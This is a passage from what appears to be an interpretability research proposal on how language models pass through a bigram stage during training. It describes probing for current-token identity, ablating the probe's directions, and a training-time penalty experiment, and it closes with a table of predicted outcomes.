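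Another check is to train the capitalisation probe on some words and test it on others. Conneau and colleagues split their data this way when probing for verb tense, so that probes could not rely on having seen the same verb form in training.

Barez and colleagues stress that researchers should be careful about what they conclude from the presence of information in a network. To test whether the model uses token identity, researchers would find the directions the probe uses, subtract each vector's component along them, and repeat until a new probe does no better than chance. They would then run the remaining layers on the altered vectors and measure the predictions.

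If a model matched the bigram table exactly, removing the current token's identity should raise its loss on bigram text from 2.04 bits per byte to at most about 2.89, the loss from predicting by frequency alone. This assumes that the rest of the network still works normally. Removing the same number of random directions would show how much damage the procedure itself does.

Several runs would show how much the curves vary by chance, but they might not reveal the cause. Van der Wal and colleagues note that early changes may happen at such similar steps in every run that the runs differ too little to link one change to another. They suggest that researchers may need to intervene during training.

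Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) tested such an intervention in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*. They studied attention heads in BERT that focus on grammatically related words. Across random seeds, the strength of this pattern did not correlate with the model's abilities. But when they penalised this attention in the loss, the model failed to develop complex grammatical abilities. Applying the penalty for only the first 3,000 steps improved later performance, although the advantage stopped being significant in longer runs. They conclude that the attention pattern competes with other useful strategies during training.

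A similar experiment could penalise divergence from the bigram table until step 2,000, then return to the normal loss. This should keep the model in its bigram stage for longer. If moving away from the table makes the current token harder to decode, decodability should also start to decline later.

| Measurement | Result that would support the n-gram account | Result that would count against it |
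|---|---|---|
| Late-layer decodability of the current token | peaks near the best bigram fit in every run | keeps rising, or first falls thousands of steps later |
| Removing the current token's identity | damages predictions most near the best bigram fit | does as much damage later, or more |
| Tokens since the sentence began | no peak near the best bigram fit | rises and falls together with token identity |
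| More flexible probes | show the same decline as linear probes | recover the lost accuracy |
| Longer bigram stage | delays the decline in decodability | leaves the timing unchanged |

The penalty could also slow learning overall, which would postpone the decline for an unrelated reason. Researchers could check this with a comparison run that uses a lower learning rate and no penalty. If the two runs reach the same loss on ordinary text but only the penalised one still matches the bigram table closely, the n-gram account predicts that probes will also read the current token more accurately from the penalised model's late layers than from the other model's.
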